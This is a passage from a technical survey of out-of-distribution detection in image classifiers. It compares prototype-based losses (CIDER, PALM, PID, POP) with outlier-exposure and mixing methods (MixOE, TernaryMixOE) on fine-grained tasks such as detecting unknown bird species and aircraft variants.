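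Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that compactness helps detection. They built networks with two embeddings, one from an encoder and one from a projector that followed it. An extra loss term kept images spread out in the encoder's embedding, while the projector's fixed weights encouraged collapse. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used eight other datasets as unknown inputs, including birds, aircraft and flowers. In a VGG17 network, the more collapsed projector detected unknown inputs better, with an FPR95 of 65.10% compared with 87.62% for the encoder. But its embedding was less useful for recognising the new classes. A small classifier trained on it had an error of 66.36%, compared with 41.85% for one trained on the encoder's embedding.

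Both effects follow from making classes compact. Known images lie closer to their class centre, so an aircraft stands out more clearly to a network trained on other kinds of object. But a new sparrow may differ from a known one only in traits that also vary within the known species, and compactness removes those traits first. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes the loss of dimensions as especially severe in networks trained on a single domain, which may make a network trained only on birds more vulnerable. Harun and colleagues took their unknown images from separate datasets, so their result does not show which effect is larger when the unknown class is a close relative of a known one.

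## Prototypes on a sphere and several prototypes per class

A Euclidean prototype loss does not constrain the length of an embedding, and differences in length can distort a distance score. Suppose two photographs of one known species have the embeddings (10, 1) and (4, 0.4), and a photograph of an unknown species has (3, 2). The two known embeddings point in the same direction but lie 6.0 units apart, while the unknown one is only 1.9 units from the nearer of them. If the network scales every embedding to length one, the known embeddings coincide and the unknown one lies 28° away. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for training on normalised embeddings. Known images tend to have longer embeddings than unknown ones, so two known images can be further from each other than an unknown image is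 from one of them.

Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them. The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the counterpart of a Gaussian on the sphere. Its density is highest in one direction and falls as the angle from that direction grows.

### CIDER

Ming and colleagues call their method CIDER. A small extra network, the projection head, reduces each embedding to 128 numbers, and the result is scaled to a vector $z$ of length one. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, also of length one. The first part of the loss, the compactness term, averages over $N$ images, where $c(i)$ is the class of image $i$:

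$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i^\top\mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}}$$

When $z$ and $\mu$ have length one, $z^\top\mu$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and their squared distance is $2-2z^\top\mu$. The compactness term is therefore the distance-based cross-entropy of the Euclidean prototype networks, restricted to the sphere, with $\gamma = 1/(2\tau)$. Ming and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1.

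The second part, the dispersion term, involves only the prototypes. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between the prototypes of classes $i$ and $j$, it is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\;\log\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{j\neq i}\; e^{\cos\theta_{ij}/\tau}\Big)$$

The exponential makes the closest pairs of prototypes dominate the inner mean, so the term mostly pushes apart classes that are near each other. By default, the full loss is $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$.

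Gradient descent does not move the prototypes. Each one is a moving average of the embeddings of its class, which the method updates with every new image and rescales to length one:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}\big(\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z\big)$$

The dispersion term can therefore affect the network only through the fresh embeddings in these averages. When Ming and colleagues learned the prototypes by gradient descent instead, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points higher over three runs.

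At test time, CIDER uses the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, which on the sphere amounts to the cosine similarity with the $k$-th most similar training image. For CIFAR-100, $k$ is 300, and since each class has 500 training images, all 300 neighbours can come from one class. A bird dataset with 30 photographs per species would need a much smaller $k$.

### Three prototypes on a circle

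A hypothetical example with three species, two of which (A and B) look alike, shows what the dispersion term adds. The embeddings are two-dimensional, so the sphere is a circle, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

| | A and B close together | Equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Angles A–B, A–C, B–C | 40°, 160°, 160° | 120°, 120°, 120° |
| Probability of A for an image exactly on A's prototype | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Dispersion term | 1.51 | −5.00 |
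| Angle from a point midway between A and B to the nearest prototype | 20° | 60° |

Moving A and B further apart would barely improve the compactness term, because the probability it gives the right species is already 0.91. The dispersion term still pushes them apart strongly. If an unknown species lands midway between A and B, equal spacing triples its angle to the nearest prototype, from 20° to 60°. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of about 21° between known test images and their own prototype, so an unknown bird would be hard to distinguish from known ones at 20° but easy at 60°.

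Their CIFAR-100 results match this account on average. Adding the dispersion term to the compactness term raised accuracy only from 75.19% to 75.35%, but it raised average AUROC from 85.67% to 87.67%. The effect varied widely between OOD sets. AUROC rose from 85.75% to 96.33% on LSUN but fell from 79.63% to 73.43% on Places365, although both are collections of scenes.

### When two classes really do look alike

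Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove what the best possible dispersion looks like. For $K$ classes, the sum of squared distances between prototypes reaches its maximum with equal angles when every pair satisfies

$$\mu_i^\top\mu_j = \frac{1}{1-K}$$

This gives an angle of 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for a hundred. With many classes, maximal dispersion means that every prototype is almost perpendicular to every other. The arrangement needs $K-1$ dimensions, so it is impossible for 200 bird species in a 128-dimensional embedding.

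CIDER reached an average angle of 87.5° on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.2° for cross-entropy but still below the maximum. Zou and colleagues argue that adjusting the prototypes during training can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Their method, DHE, spreads the prototypes before training by penalising each pair's deviation from the ideal cosine. It then keeps them fixed during training. DHE also cut the training time per pass through the data from 131 to 50 seconds.

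Equal dispersion places the prototypes of two sparrow species as far apart as those of a sparrow and an albatross. The network then has to turn the embedding by 90° in response to a tiny difference in the stripe over the eye. If it can do this for clear photographs, a third sparrow species with an intermediate stripe may land in the wide gap between the prototypes, where a detector can find it. But a blurred photograph of a known sparrow may land in the same gap, and no distance score could tell the two apart. Zou and colleagues prove a result about the positions of the prototypes, but their proof does not cover whether a network can map images of look-alike species to those positions.

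The alternative is to let related classes stay closer. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) places the prototypes according to a tree of categories before training. It uses hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge, so a branching tree fits with little distortion. Known classes lie near the edge and broader categories nearer the centre. Kasarla and colleagues expect unrelated inputs to land near the centre and related ones between the known clusters. They report better detection than contrastive methods that use a sphere. It is uncertain whether such a tree helps detect new species, since Lang and colleagues improved detection slightly whether they encouraged the biological hierarchy or suppressed it.

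### Several prototypes for one class

Using a single prototype per class also assumes that the network should map all images of a class to the same direction. In many bird species the males and females have different plumage. Suppose photographs of males lie at −50° on the circle and photographs of females at +50°. The prototype would lie at their average direction, 0°, where there are no photographs, and an unknown bird at 0° would match it better than any known bird does. Training then pulls both sexes towards 0°, so the network learns to ignore plumage differences that might have revealed a new species.

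Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found signs of this problem in CIDER on CIFAR-100, where some known images had almost no similarity to their own prototype. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes. The probability of class $c$ for an image is

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_k w_k^c\, e^{z^\top p_k^c/\tau}}{\sum_j\sum_k w_k^j\, e^{z^\top p_k^j/\tau}}$$

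where $p_k^c$ is the $k$-th prototype of class $c$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links the image to it. Training minimises $-\log p_c$ for the correct class. The image is thus free to settle near whichever prototypes of its class suit it.

If the weights sent every image to the same prototype, the other five would go unused. For each class in a batch, PALM therefore uses weights that favour the prototypes most similar to each image while giving every prototype an equal share of the images. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds these weights by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of similarities between images and prototypes. PALM then sets the smallest of each image's six weights to zero and moves the prototypes slowly towards the weighted average of their images, with $\alpha$ at 0.999.

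A further loss term draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In the example with male and female birds, this works against the separation that the extra prototypes allow. Still, Lu and colleagues found that removing the term raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 28.02% to 33.77%. The temperature $\tau$ mattered more than any of these choices, with an FPR95 of 49.70% at 0.05 and 52.88% at 0.2.

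### Choosing the number of prototypes

Six prototypes may be too few for one class and too many for another. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes that were less than about 8° apart. These pairs involved 9.17% of all prototypes, and the affected classes included leopards and tigers. Evidently, a loss term that pushes classes apart does not guarantee that similar-looking classes separate.

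Their remedy, APEX, decides the number of prototypes before training. It takes embeddings from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and fits each class with mixtures of one or more Gaussian clusters. For class $c$ with $n_c$ images it picks the number of clusters $k$ that minimises

$$N(k)\ln n_c - 2\ln \hat L_c(k)$$

where $N(k)$ counts the parameters of the mixture and $\hat L_c(k)$ measures how well it fits. An extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. APEX also shortens the distances to classes whose prototypes are tight and far from other classes. A species with a close look-alike gets less of this discount, so the detector is stricter around it. That should catch more unknown relatives, at the price of rejecting more known birds of that species.

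*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) presents a second method from the same group, PID ("prototype birth and death"), which changes the number of prototypes during training. PID starts from PALM's losses and weights and adds two rules.

The birth rule measures the variance of the images that belong to each prototype. If it stays above twice the average for that class, the prototype covers too varied a group, and PID splits it in two along the direction in which its images vary most. The death rule uses a ratio of cosine distances (one minus the cosine):

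$$B = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest prototype of the same class}}$$

PID removes prototypes with a $B$ below 2.5. If a sparrow's winter plumage prototype lies 0.2 from its summer prototype and 0.4 from another species, $B$ is 2 and PID removes the winter prototype. If the other species were 0.6 away, $B$ would be 3 and PID would keep it. Many prototypes might fall below the threshold in a dataset of look-alike species, but Peng and colleagues did not test PID on such a dataset.

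On CIFAR-100, prototypes were added between epochs 200 and 250 and removed over the next 50 epochs. Their number peaked at 726 and ended at 168. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. The method's final advantage over PALM, which keeps 600 prototypes, therefore cannot come from having more prototypes.

Both rules contributed to the result. The average FPR95 was 25.27% with both, 34.42% without deaths, 41.20% without births and 43.04% with neither. But small changes to the birth threshold made the result much worse. The FPR95 was 36.70% at 1.9 times the class average and 38.56% at 2.1 times. All five alternative thresholds did worse than the 33.41% that Peng and colleagues measured for PALM, so PID's lead depends on a setting that a user would have to find without any OOD examples.

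### Prototypes for imagined unknowns

All these methods hope that unknown inputs will fall into the gaps between classes. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, instead put prototypes into the classifier to represent unknown inputs. Their method, POP, needs no outlier images. It starts from a tree of the known classes and defines the distance $d_{ij}$ between two classes as the height of their lowest common ancestor. The required cosine between their weight vectors is

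$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}$$

A matrix decomposition yields unit vectors with exactly these cosines, and POP uses them as the network's fixed last layer. POP adds the outlier prototypes in the same step, at a distance larger than any between known classes.

Gong and colleagues illustrate this with deer, horses and ships. Deer and horse are at distance 1 from each other and 3 from ship, and one outlier prototype is at distance 4 from all three. The resulting angles are 60° between deer and horse, 75.5° between either animal and ship, and 78.5° between the outlier prototype and each class. Maximal dispersion would put all four vectors 109.5° apart, so POP gives up much of the possible separation to keep related classes together.

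No training image has an outlier label. The outlier prototypes appear only in the denominator of the softmax, so training pushes known images away from them. An unknown image that is mapped near an outlier prototype gets a lower probability for every known class. In the three-class example, the network's confidence in the region between the classes dropped from around 60% to around 30%.

POP also changes the loss for misclassified images by subtracting $1-s_{ij}$ from the cosine for the correct class. This penalises mistaking a deer for a ship (0.75) more than mistaking it for a horse (0.5). The loss therefore penalises confusion between look-alikes least, although a fine-grained detector needs to distinguish them. At test time, the score is the highest cosine multiplied by the length of the embedding, which normalisation discards.

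Replacing the hierarchical vectors with random perpendicular ones raised the average FPR95 from 47.82% to 63.06% on CIFAR-100 and from 16.53% to 32.43% on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence here against using the same angle between every pair of classes, although the network had to use fixed vectors in both cases.

### How large the gains are

The table shows each method's average FPR95 next to that of the competing method it was compared with in its paper. KNN+ combines a contrastive loss with the nearest-neighbour score, NPOS trains on artificial outliers in the embedding, and ViM is a post-hoc score that uses both embeddings and logits.

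| Method | Backbone | Known classes | Rival | FPR95, rival → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | KNN+ | 60.22% → 46.89% |
| DHE | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | CIDER | 48.89% → 43.52% |
| PALM | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | CIDER | 40.85% → 28.02% |
| PID | ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | PALM | 33.41% → 25.27% |
| POP | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | NPOS | 24.23% → 16.53% |
| POP | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | ViM | 54.12% → 47.82% |
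| POP | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200 | MSP | 42.73% → 37.31% |

The first four rows use the same five OOD sets: house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). For its CIFAR models, POP replaces LSUN and iSUN with handwritten digits, TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset. For ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, it uses the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and four other photo collections. None of the models in the table were trained on a fine-grained dataset.

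The table lists three different results for CIDER, from 40.85% to 48.89%, although the backbone and datasets are the same. DHE's 5.4-point gain is smaller than that spread. PALM's own figure is better than its average over three training runs, which was 31.34%.

Some of the gains also depend on using the settings that perform best on the OOD test sets. CIDER's 46.89% was obtained with the value of $\alpha$ that had the best average on those sets. POP multiplies its cosines by a constant before the softmax, and its 47.82% on CIFAR-100 is the best result among four values of that constant. With a constant of 10 instead of 5, the result was 53.12%, only a point better than ViM.

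### Closer unknowns

The task closest to a fine-grained test in these studies is rejecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100. The two datasets share no classes, but some are related, such as pickup truck in CIFAR-100 and truck in CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues report the AUROC of several methods on this task and on rejecting images of house numbers, all with a ResNet-34.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
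|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with MSP | 79.80% | 76.30% |
| KNN+ | 92.78% | 75.91% |
| CIDER | 95.17% | 73.30% |
| PALM | 99.23% | 70.21% |
| PID | 99.56% | 67.71% |

Each method in the table rejects house numbers better than the one above it, but rejects CIFAR-10 worse. The training objective may not be the only cause, because the energy score on a cross-entropy network also reached only 70.50% on CIFAR-10. But POP has the same weakness with a different score. Its AUROC was 76.74% on CIFAR-10, against 78.54% for MSP, and 78.09% on the hard ImageNet classes, against 79.92% for MSP.

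PID looks better on other sets labelled near-OOD. On two versions of ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, it reached AUROCs of 96.00% and 80.44%, compared with 72.88% and 70.74% for MSP. Both versions come from ImageNet, so the large gap between PID's two scores suggests that it may react partly to how the images were prepared. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of how it handles unknown classes related to the known ones. They fit the concern that compact classes lose the details that would distinguish a related unknown class, and extra prototypes have not visibly solved that problem.

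## The view that training must cover the region next to the known classes

Zhang and colleagues briefly trained an existing bird classifier further with outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. The classifier then rejected 98.0% of images of aircraft, cars and butterflies, up from 68.7%, but its rejection rate for new bird species fell slightly, from 22.4% to 21.4%.

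They attribute the difference to where the images land in the embedding. Unrelated pictures mostly land away from the known species, but many new species land right beside them, where the extra training had little effect. Masana and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in their digit experiment by training on other unfamiliar digits. Someone building a bird classifier usually has no photographs of the species it will fail to recognise, so Zhang and colleagues blend images of known birds with unrelated pictures to make artificial images for the region next to the known species.

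### Outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposed training detectors against an auxiliary dataset of outliers, because varied images and text are available in enormous quantities. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the method adds a second term to cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x_{\text{out}})$$

Here $x$ is a known image of class $y$, $x_{\text{out}}$ is an outlier, and $\beta$ is a weight. The new term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of $1/K$ for the outlier. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $\beta(p_k - 1/K)$. If a network that classifies 100 species gives a teapot a probability of 0.60 for "albatross", the gradient for the albatross logit is $0.59\beta$. Training therefore lowers that logit, and the gradient shrinks to zero as the probability approaches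 0.01.

The outliers need no labels, and they don't have to resemble the inputs the detector will later receive. Zhang and colleagues credit the 2018 work with showing that real and varied outliers lower a network's confidence on unseen inputs better than artificially generated ones.

### Four test environments and a filtered outlier set

To test this on fine-grained data, Zhang and colleagues applied the held-out class design to aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. The butterfly test has 150 known and 50 held-out species, and the bird test has 200 and 55. These datasets have few images per class, with about 37 training photographs per bird species. Each aircraft split has only about 330 held-out images, so chance alone can easily move a rejection rate of 25% by two or three points.

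The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of photographs found by searching Flickr and Google for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Zhang and colleagues removed the 491,000 images from categories related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left about 1.9 million. They did this to avoid a flaw they saw in an earlier fine-grained experiment, whose ImageNet outliers overlapped with the birds and dogs that the detector later had to reject.

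The filter applies only to the outliers. All the networks were ResNet-50s that started from ordinary ImageNet weights. This pre-training may have made the absolute rejection rates somewhat too high, although every method had the same starting point.

Each network first trained for 90 passes over the known classes with cross-entropy. The outlier methods then trained that network for another 10 passes, using at most 70,000 of the outliers.

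### Where the outliers lie

Zhang and colleagues projected the standard network's embeddings into two dimensions, fitting the projection only to known images. The coarse-grained OOD images occupied a compact region that partly overlapped one known cluster. The training outliers surrounded this region, even though none of them showed the objects in it. New species spread much more widely, with many close to or inside known clusters, and the outliers did not cover that area.

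In a two-dimensional plot, mixtures of known images and outliers did cover the region next to the known classes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because images that are far apart in 2,048 dimensions can land on the same spot in the plot. A blend of a sparrow and a teapot also differs obviously from a new sparrow species, which is a complete bird. Only testing can show whether training on such blends carries over to real unknown species.

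### Mixture outlier exposure

The method, MixOE, draws a known image, an outlier and a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The linear version averages the two images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{out}}$$

The other version, MixOE-cut, pastes part of one image into the other, as CutMix does with two known images. Both use the same soft target, where $y$ stands for the label written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $U$ gives every class $1/K$:

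$$\tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,U$$

The target confidence for the known class is therefore $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$. With $K = 100$ classes and a mixing weight of $\lambda = 0.7$, it is 0.703, and every other class gets 0.003. At a weight of 0.1 the target confidence is 0.109, and at zero it is 0.01. Confidence should fall linearly as the outlier replaces more of the known bird in the mixture.

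Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ also sets a target of 0.703, but for intact photographs of known birds. MixOE lowers the target only for mixed photographs, in proportion to how much of the image comes from an outlier.

The full loss adds the cross-entropy of the mixed image, weighted by $\beta$, to that of the intact one. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the part for the mixed image splits in two:

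$$L_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\big[-\log p_y(\tilde x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(\tilde x)\Big]$$

The first bracket is ordinary classification and the second is outlier exposure, both applied to the same mixed image. Fixing $\lambda$ at zero turns MixOE into plain outlier exposure. The gradient for each logit is the current probability minus the target, scaled by $\beta$. Suppose the known species has a weight of 0.7 in the mixture. If the network gives it a probability of 0.95, training lowers its logit with a strength of $0.247\beta$. If the network gives it 0.50, training raises the logit with a strength of $0.203\beta$.

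One weakness of MixOE-cut is that the target depends only on how much of the image the patch covers, not on what the patch hides. A patch over 30% of the image may cover only sky, or it may cover the head that distinguishes two sparrow species.

### Results on the four datasets

The table gives TNR95, the share of OOD inputs rejected, averaged over three splits. All three methods use MSP as the score. The first figure in each cell is for coarse-grained OOD inputs and the second for fine-grained ones.

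| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Outlier exposure | MixOE-cut | Fine-grained change, outlier exposure | Fine-grained change, MixOE-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2% / 21.4% | 98.8% / 20.1% | 99.2% / 29.4% | −1.3 | +8.0 |
| Cars | 87.4% / 56.1% | 99.9% / 52.5% | 99.9% / 68.9% | −3.6 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | 88.5% / 32.8% | 93.4% / 31.0% | 93.9% / 40.2% | −1.8 | +7.4 |
| Birds | 68.7% / 22.4% | 98.0% / 21.4% | 91.9% / 26.7% | −1.0 | +4.3 |

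On all four datasets, MixOE-cut improved fine-grained detection, while outlier exposure made it slightly worse. Both methods added the same number of training passes, so the extra training cannot explain the difference. MixOE also used half as many outliers per step as outlier exposure.

Despite the gains, the detector still accepts at least 59% of the unknown classes on every dataset except cars, and 73% on birds. MixOE-cut is also six points worse than outlier exposure at coarse-grained detection on birds.

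The linear version gained 6.1, 6.9, 5.7 and 4.3 points, in the same order. It was less dependable on aircraft, where it raised the rate from 29.9% to 41.4% on one split and lowered it from 18.5% to 16.5% on another.

### Does better accuracy explain the gain?

MixOE-cut also raised the networks' accuracy on the known classes by 1.1 points on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixtures close to a known class act as extra training images, which matters when a class has only a few dozen images. More accurate classifiers tend to detect unknown classes better, so the gain in accuracy could explain part of the improvement in detection.

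The gain in accuracy probably accounts for little of the gain in detection. Accuracy rose most on birds (1.4 points), where detection improved least, and rose least on aircraft (0.5 points), where detection improved second most. On cars, both versions of MixOE raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but the linear version raised TNR95 by 6.9 points and the cut version raised it by 12.8.

A rough calculation supports this. In the ImageNet test of Krumpl and colleagues, each extra point of accuracy raised AUROC by 0.23 points when nothing else changed, because fewer known images were misclassified. At that rate, 1.1 points of accuracy would add about 0.25 points of AUROC, much less than the 2.0 to 2.6 points by which MixOE-cut raised fine-grained AUROC.

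### How much of the gain needs outliers

Mixing known images only with each other is a better test of the coverage argument. Zhang and colleagues did this and still found gains in fine-grained detection, though smaller ones. The table compares the changes in TNR95 over MSP for the cut versions.

| Dataset | Fine-grained, known images only | Fine-grained, MixOE-cut | Coarse-grained, known images only |
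|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +3.5 | +8.0 | −4.1 |
| Cars | +9.1 | +12.8 | −12.2 |
| Butterflies | +2.4 | +7.4 | −2.9 |
| Birds | +2.3 | +4.3 | −4.4 |

Training without outliers therefore achieves between a third and 70% of the fine-grained gain. Adding outliers provides the rest and prevents the loss in coarse-grained detection. When two known species are mixed, the target for the more prominent one is always at least 0.5, so a network trained only on such mixtures never learns to give every class a low probability.

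Jia and colleagues found that CutMix lowered AUROC in all seven of their networks, which seems to contradict the fine-grained gains. However, they scored images with the maximum logit, which works less well when mixing makes logits smaller. Zhang and colleagues used MSP and added mixing only briefly at the end of training. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The average fine-grained gain from mixing known images was also small, at most 1.6 AUROC points for the cut version and 1.9 for the linear one.

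Simply adding outlier exposure to this kind of mixing does not work. Accuracy fell by up to 10 points, and TNR95 was as much as 10 points lower than MSP's on coarse-grained inputs and 20 points lower on fine-grained ones. Some mixed images of two known bird species land in the same part of the embedding as the outliers. Training then pushes the model toward high confidence in two species for the mixed image and no confidence in any species for a nearby outlier.

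### TernaryMixOE and the levels of an aircraft catalogue

Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, kept the known-with-outlier mixtures of MixOE and added mixtures of two known images as a third loss term. They reasoned that an unknown aircraft variant is likely to look like something between two known ones. With $\lambda$ as the mixing weight and $\gamma$ as the weight of the new term, the addition is

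$$\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{Mix}(x,x',\lambda),\ \lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $x$ and $x'$ are two known images with labels $y$ and $y'$.

They also compute a separate AUROC for each level of the catalogue, because a single AUROC over all held-out aircraft combines easy and hard cases. They call this hierarchical AUROC. As in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the levels are a new manufacturer, a new family and a new variant. In one of their splits, examples of these are de Havilland aircraft, the Airbus A340 and the Boeing 737-400, respectively.

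A second measure applies to a system in which an object detector finds aircraft in satellite images and passes them to a classifier. The detector may pass on an unknown aircraft, which an analyst would want to know about, or it may mistake a piece of jetway for an aircraft. Fleischmann and colleagues call the first "semantic" OOD and the second "true" OOD. Ideally, one confidence threshold would separate known aircraft from unknown ones, and a lower threshold would separate unknown aircraft from jetways. The measure, semantic-versus-true AUROC, is the probability that a random unknown aircraft gets a higher confidence than a random unrelated object. They used photographs of dogs, places and cars as the unrelated objects.

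The table averages the aircraft splits and uses MSP as the score.

| Training | AUROC, new manufacturer | AUROC, new family | AUROC, new variant | FPR95, new variant | Semantic-versus-true AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.14% | 88.43% | 75.39% | 68.28% | 81.96% |
| Outlier exposure | 88.37% | 87.46% | 72.63% | 75.33% | 100.00% |
| MixOE-cut | 94.93% | 90.51% | 79.31% | 59.38% | 99.27% |
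| TernaryMixOE | 93.64% | 88.78% | 80.81% | 49.93% | 92.93% |

The extra term in TernaryMixOE helped only with new variants, where it cut FPR95 by more than nine points compared with MixOE-cut. It made new manufacturers and new families harder to detect. Overall AUROC alone would not have shown the gain on new variants, because TernaryMixOE's was lower (88.86% against 89.63%). The two methods had practically identical accuracy on the known aircraft (93.22% and 93.23%), so accuracy cannot explain why TernaryMixOE detects new variants better.

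The perfect semantic-versus-true score of outlier exposure is less impressive than it seems, because a network that confidently mistook every unknown aircraft for a known one would also separate unknown aircraft perfectly from dogs. The test is also easier because the dog photographs overlap with ImageNet, from which Fleischmann and colleagues took their outliers. The network may therefore have trained on some of the images it had to reject. ImageNet also includes aircraft, and Fleischmann and colleagues describe no filtering of the outliers. Outlier exposure may thus have taught the network to be unsure about pictures of known aircraft, which could have contributed to its poor result on new variants.

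### Ships seen from above

The same methods ranked differently on ShipsRSImageNet, a collection of 13,065 ships in satellite and aerial images. Fleischmann and colleagues cropped each ship from its image and trained on the identified military classes, such as submarines and aircraft carriers. Civilian ships were the easier unknown group, and the harder one was "other military", a catch-all class for warships without their own category. One caption in the study swaps the two difficulty levels, so the column headings here follow the study's text.

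| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, civilian | AUROC, other military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.81% | 89.54% | 76.87% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.12% | 96.95% | 85.48% |
| MixOE-cut | 95.15% | 93.99% | 79.51% |
| TernaryMixOE | 95.55% | 95.52% | 82.98% |

Plain outlier exposure gave the best detection on both groups, although both mixing methods classified the known ships more accurately.

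Fleischmann and colleagues suggest that mixing may have done worse because the ships vary enormously in resolution, from detailed hulls to small blurs. If a faint ship is blended with a sharp photograph at a weight of 0.7, nothing may remain that identifies the ship's class. The model is still trained to predict that class with a confidence of about 0.7, which plain outlier exposure never does.

The other guess is that mixing helps less because the viewpoints differ. The ships appear from above, while most ImageNet outliers were photographed from eye level. A mixture of the two may look so unlike any real ship that the network can recognise it by the mismatch without learning anything about unfamiliar ships. But plain outlier exposure also used mostly eye-level outliers, and it worked well.

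Fleischmann and colleagues did not test either guess. The result also comes from one choice of known classes and, at the harder level, a single catch-all class, "other military", which may contain ships that look quite unlike the known ones. Detecting such ships would be a less fine-grained task than detecting a new variant of a familiar aircraft, though the two tasks were about equally difficult for models trained with cross-entropy.

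### When outliers are already close

Mixing has also performed worse than plain outliers on general benchmarks. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 classes as outliers. On near-OOD inputs, which included the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 84.51%, compared with 83.34% for MSP without outliers and 82.57% for MixOE.

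This result may be consistent with the coverage argument. The 800 other ImageNet classes presumably include many that are related to the known ones, so real images may already cover much of the region that MixOE fills with artificial images. In the filtered tests of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the outlier set contained nothing related to the known classes.

The CIFAR-100 results show another way outliers can be misleading. Wan and colleagues took the training outliers from Tiny ImageNet and excluded their classes from the test. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 0.21% and an AUROC of 99.89% on other Tiny ImageNet classes, but 61.26% and 76.70% on CIFAR-10. MixOE was more even, with AUROCs of 83.73% and 78.17%. With outlier exposure, the network seems to have learned largely to recognise which dataset a picture came from, a problem that tests with held-out classes mostly avoid.

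Wan and colleagues propose a different change to the training target, arguing that a uniform target ignores that a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. In their method, the target for an outlier is the network's own prediction, computed after dividing the logits by a learned temperature $T$. If the logits for truck, cat and dog are 4, 0 and 0, the network's probability for truck is 0.96. With $T = 4$, the target is 0.58 for truck and 0.21 for each of the other two. A second term raises the temperature to bring the targets closer to uniform.

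On the hard ImageNet classes, AUROC rose from 82.14% to 83.49%. On CIFAR-10 inputs, the closest unknowns for the CIFAR-100 network, it rose only from 76.70% to 76.76%. The idea may suit fine-grained detection less well, because if a new sparrow keeps its resemblance to a known one, the network also keeps some of the confidence that a detector needs to remove.

### Mixing logits instead of images

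Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the mixing from the input to the output of the network. They run the known image and the outlier through the network separately and average the two sets of logits:

$$\tilde z = \lambda z(x) + (1-\lambda)\,z(x_{\text{out}})$$

Cross-entropy then compares $\tilde z$ with the same soft target that MixOE uses. The stated reason for using logits is that classes are more clearly separated there than in the pixels.

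The soft target fits mixed logits badly. Suppose there are 100 classes, an outlier whose logits are all equal, and a known image whose top logit leads all the others by $d$. The lead in the mixture is $\lambda d$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target requires a lead of 4.6, so $d$ would have to be 9.2. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the required lead is 2.5, so $d$ would have to be 25, and at $\lambda = 0.9$, $d$ would have to be 7.6. No single value of $d$ satisfies all three. More importantly, the network never processes a mixed image, so this loss does not directly control its behavior between known images and outliers.

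A second term restores that control. It penalises the distance between the mixed logits and the logits that the network computes for the mixed image $\tilde x$:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \lVert \tilde z - z(\tilde x)\rVert_2$$

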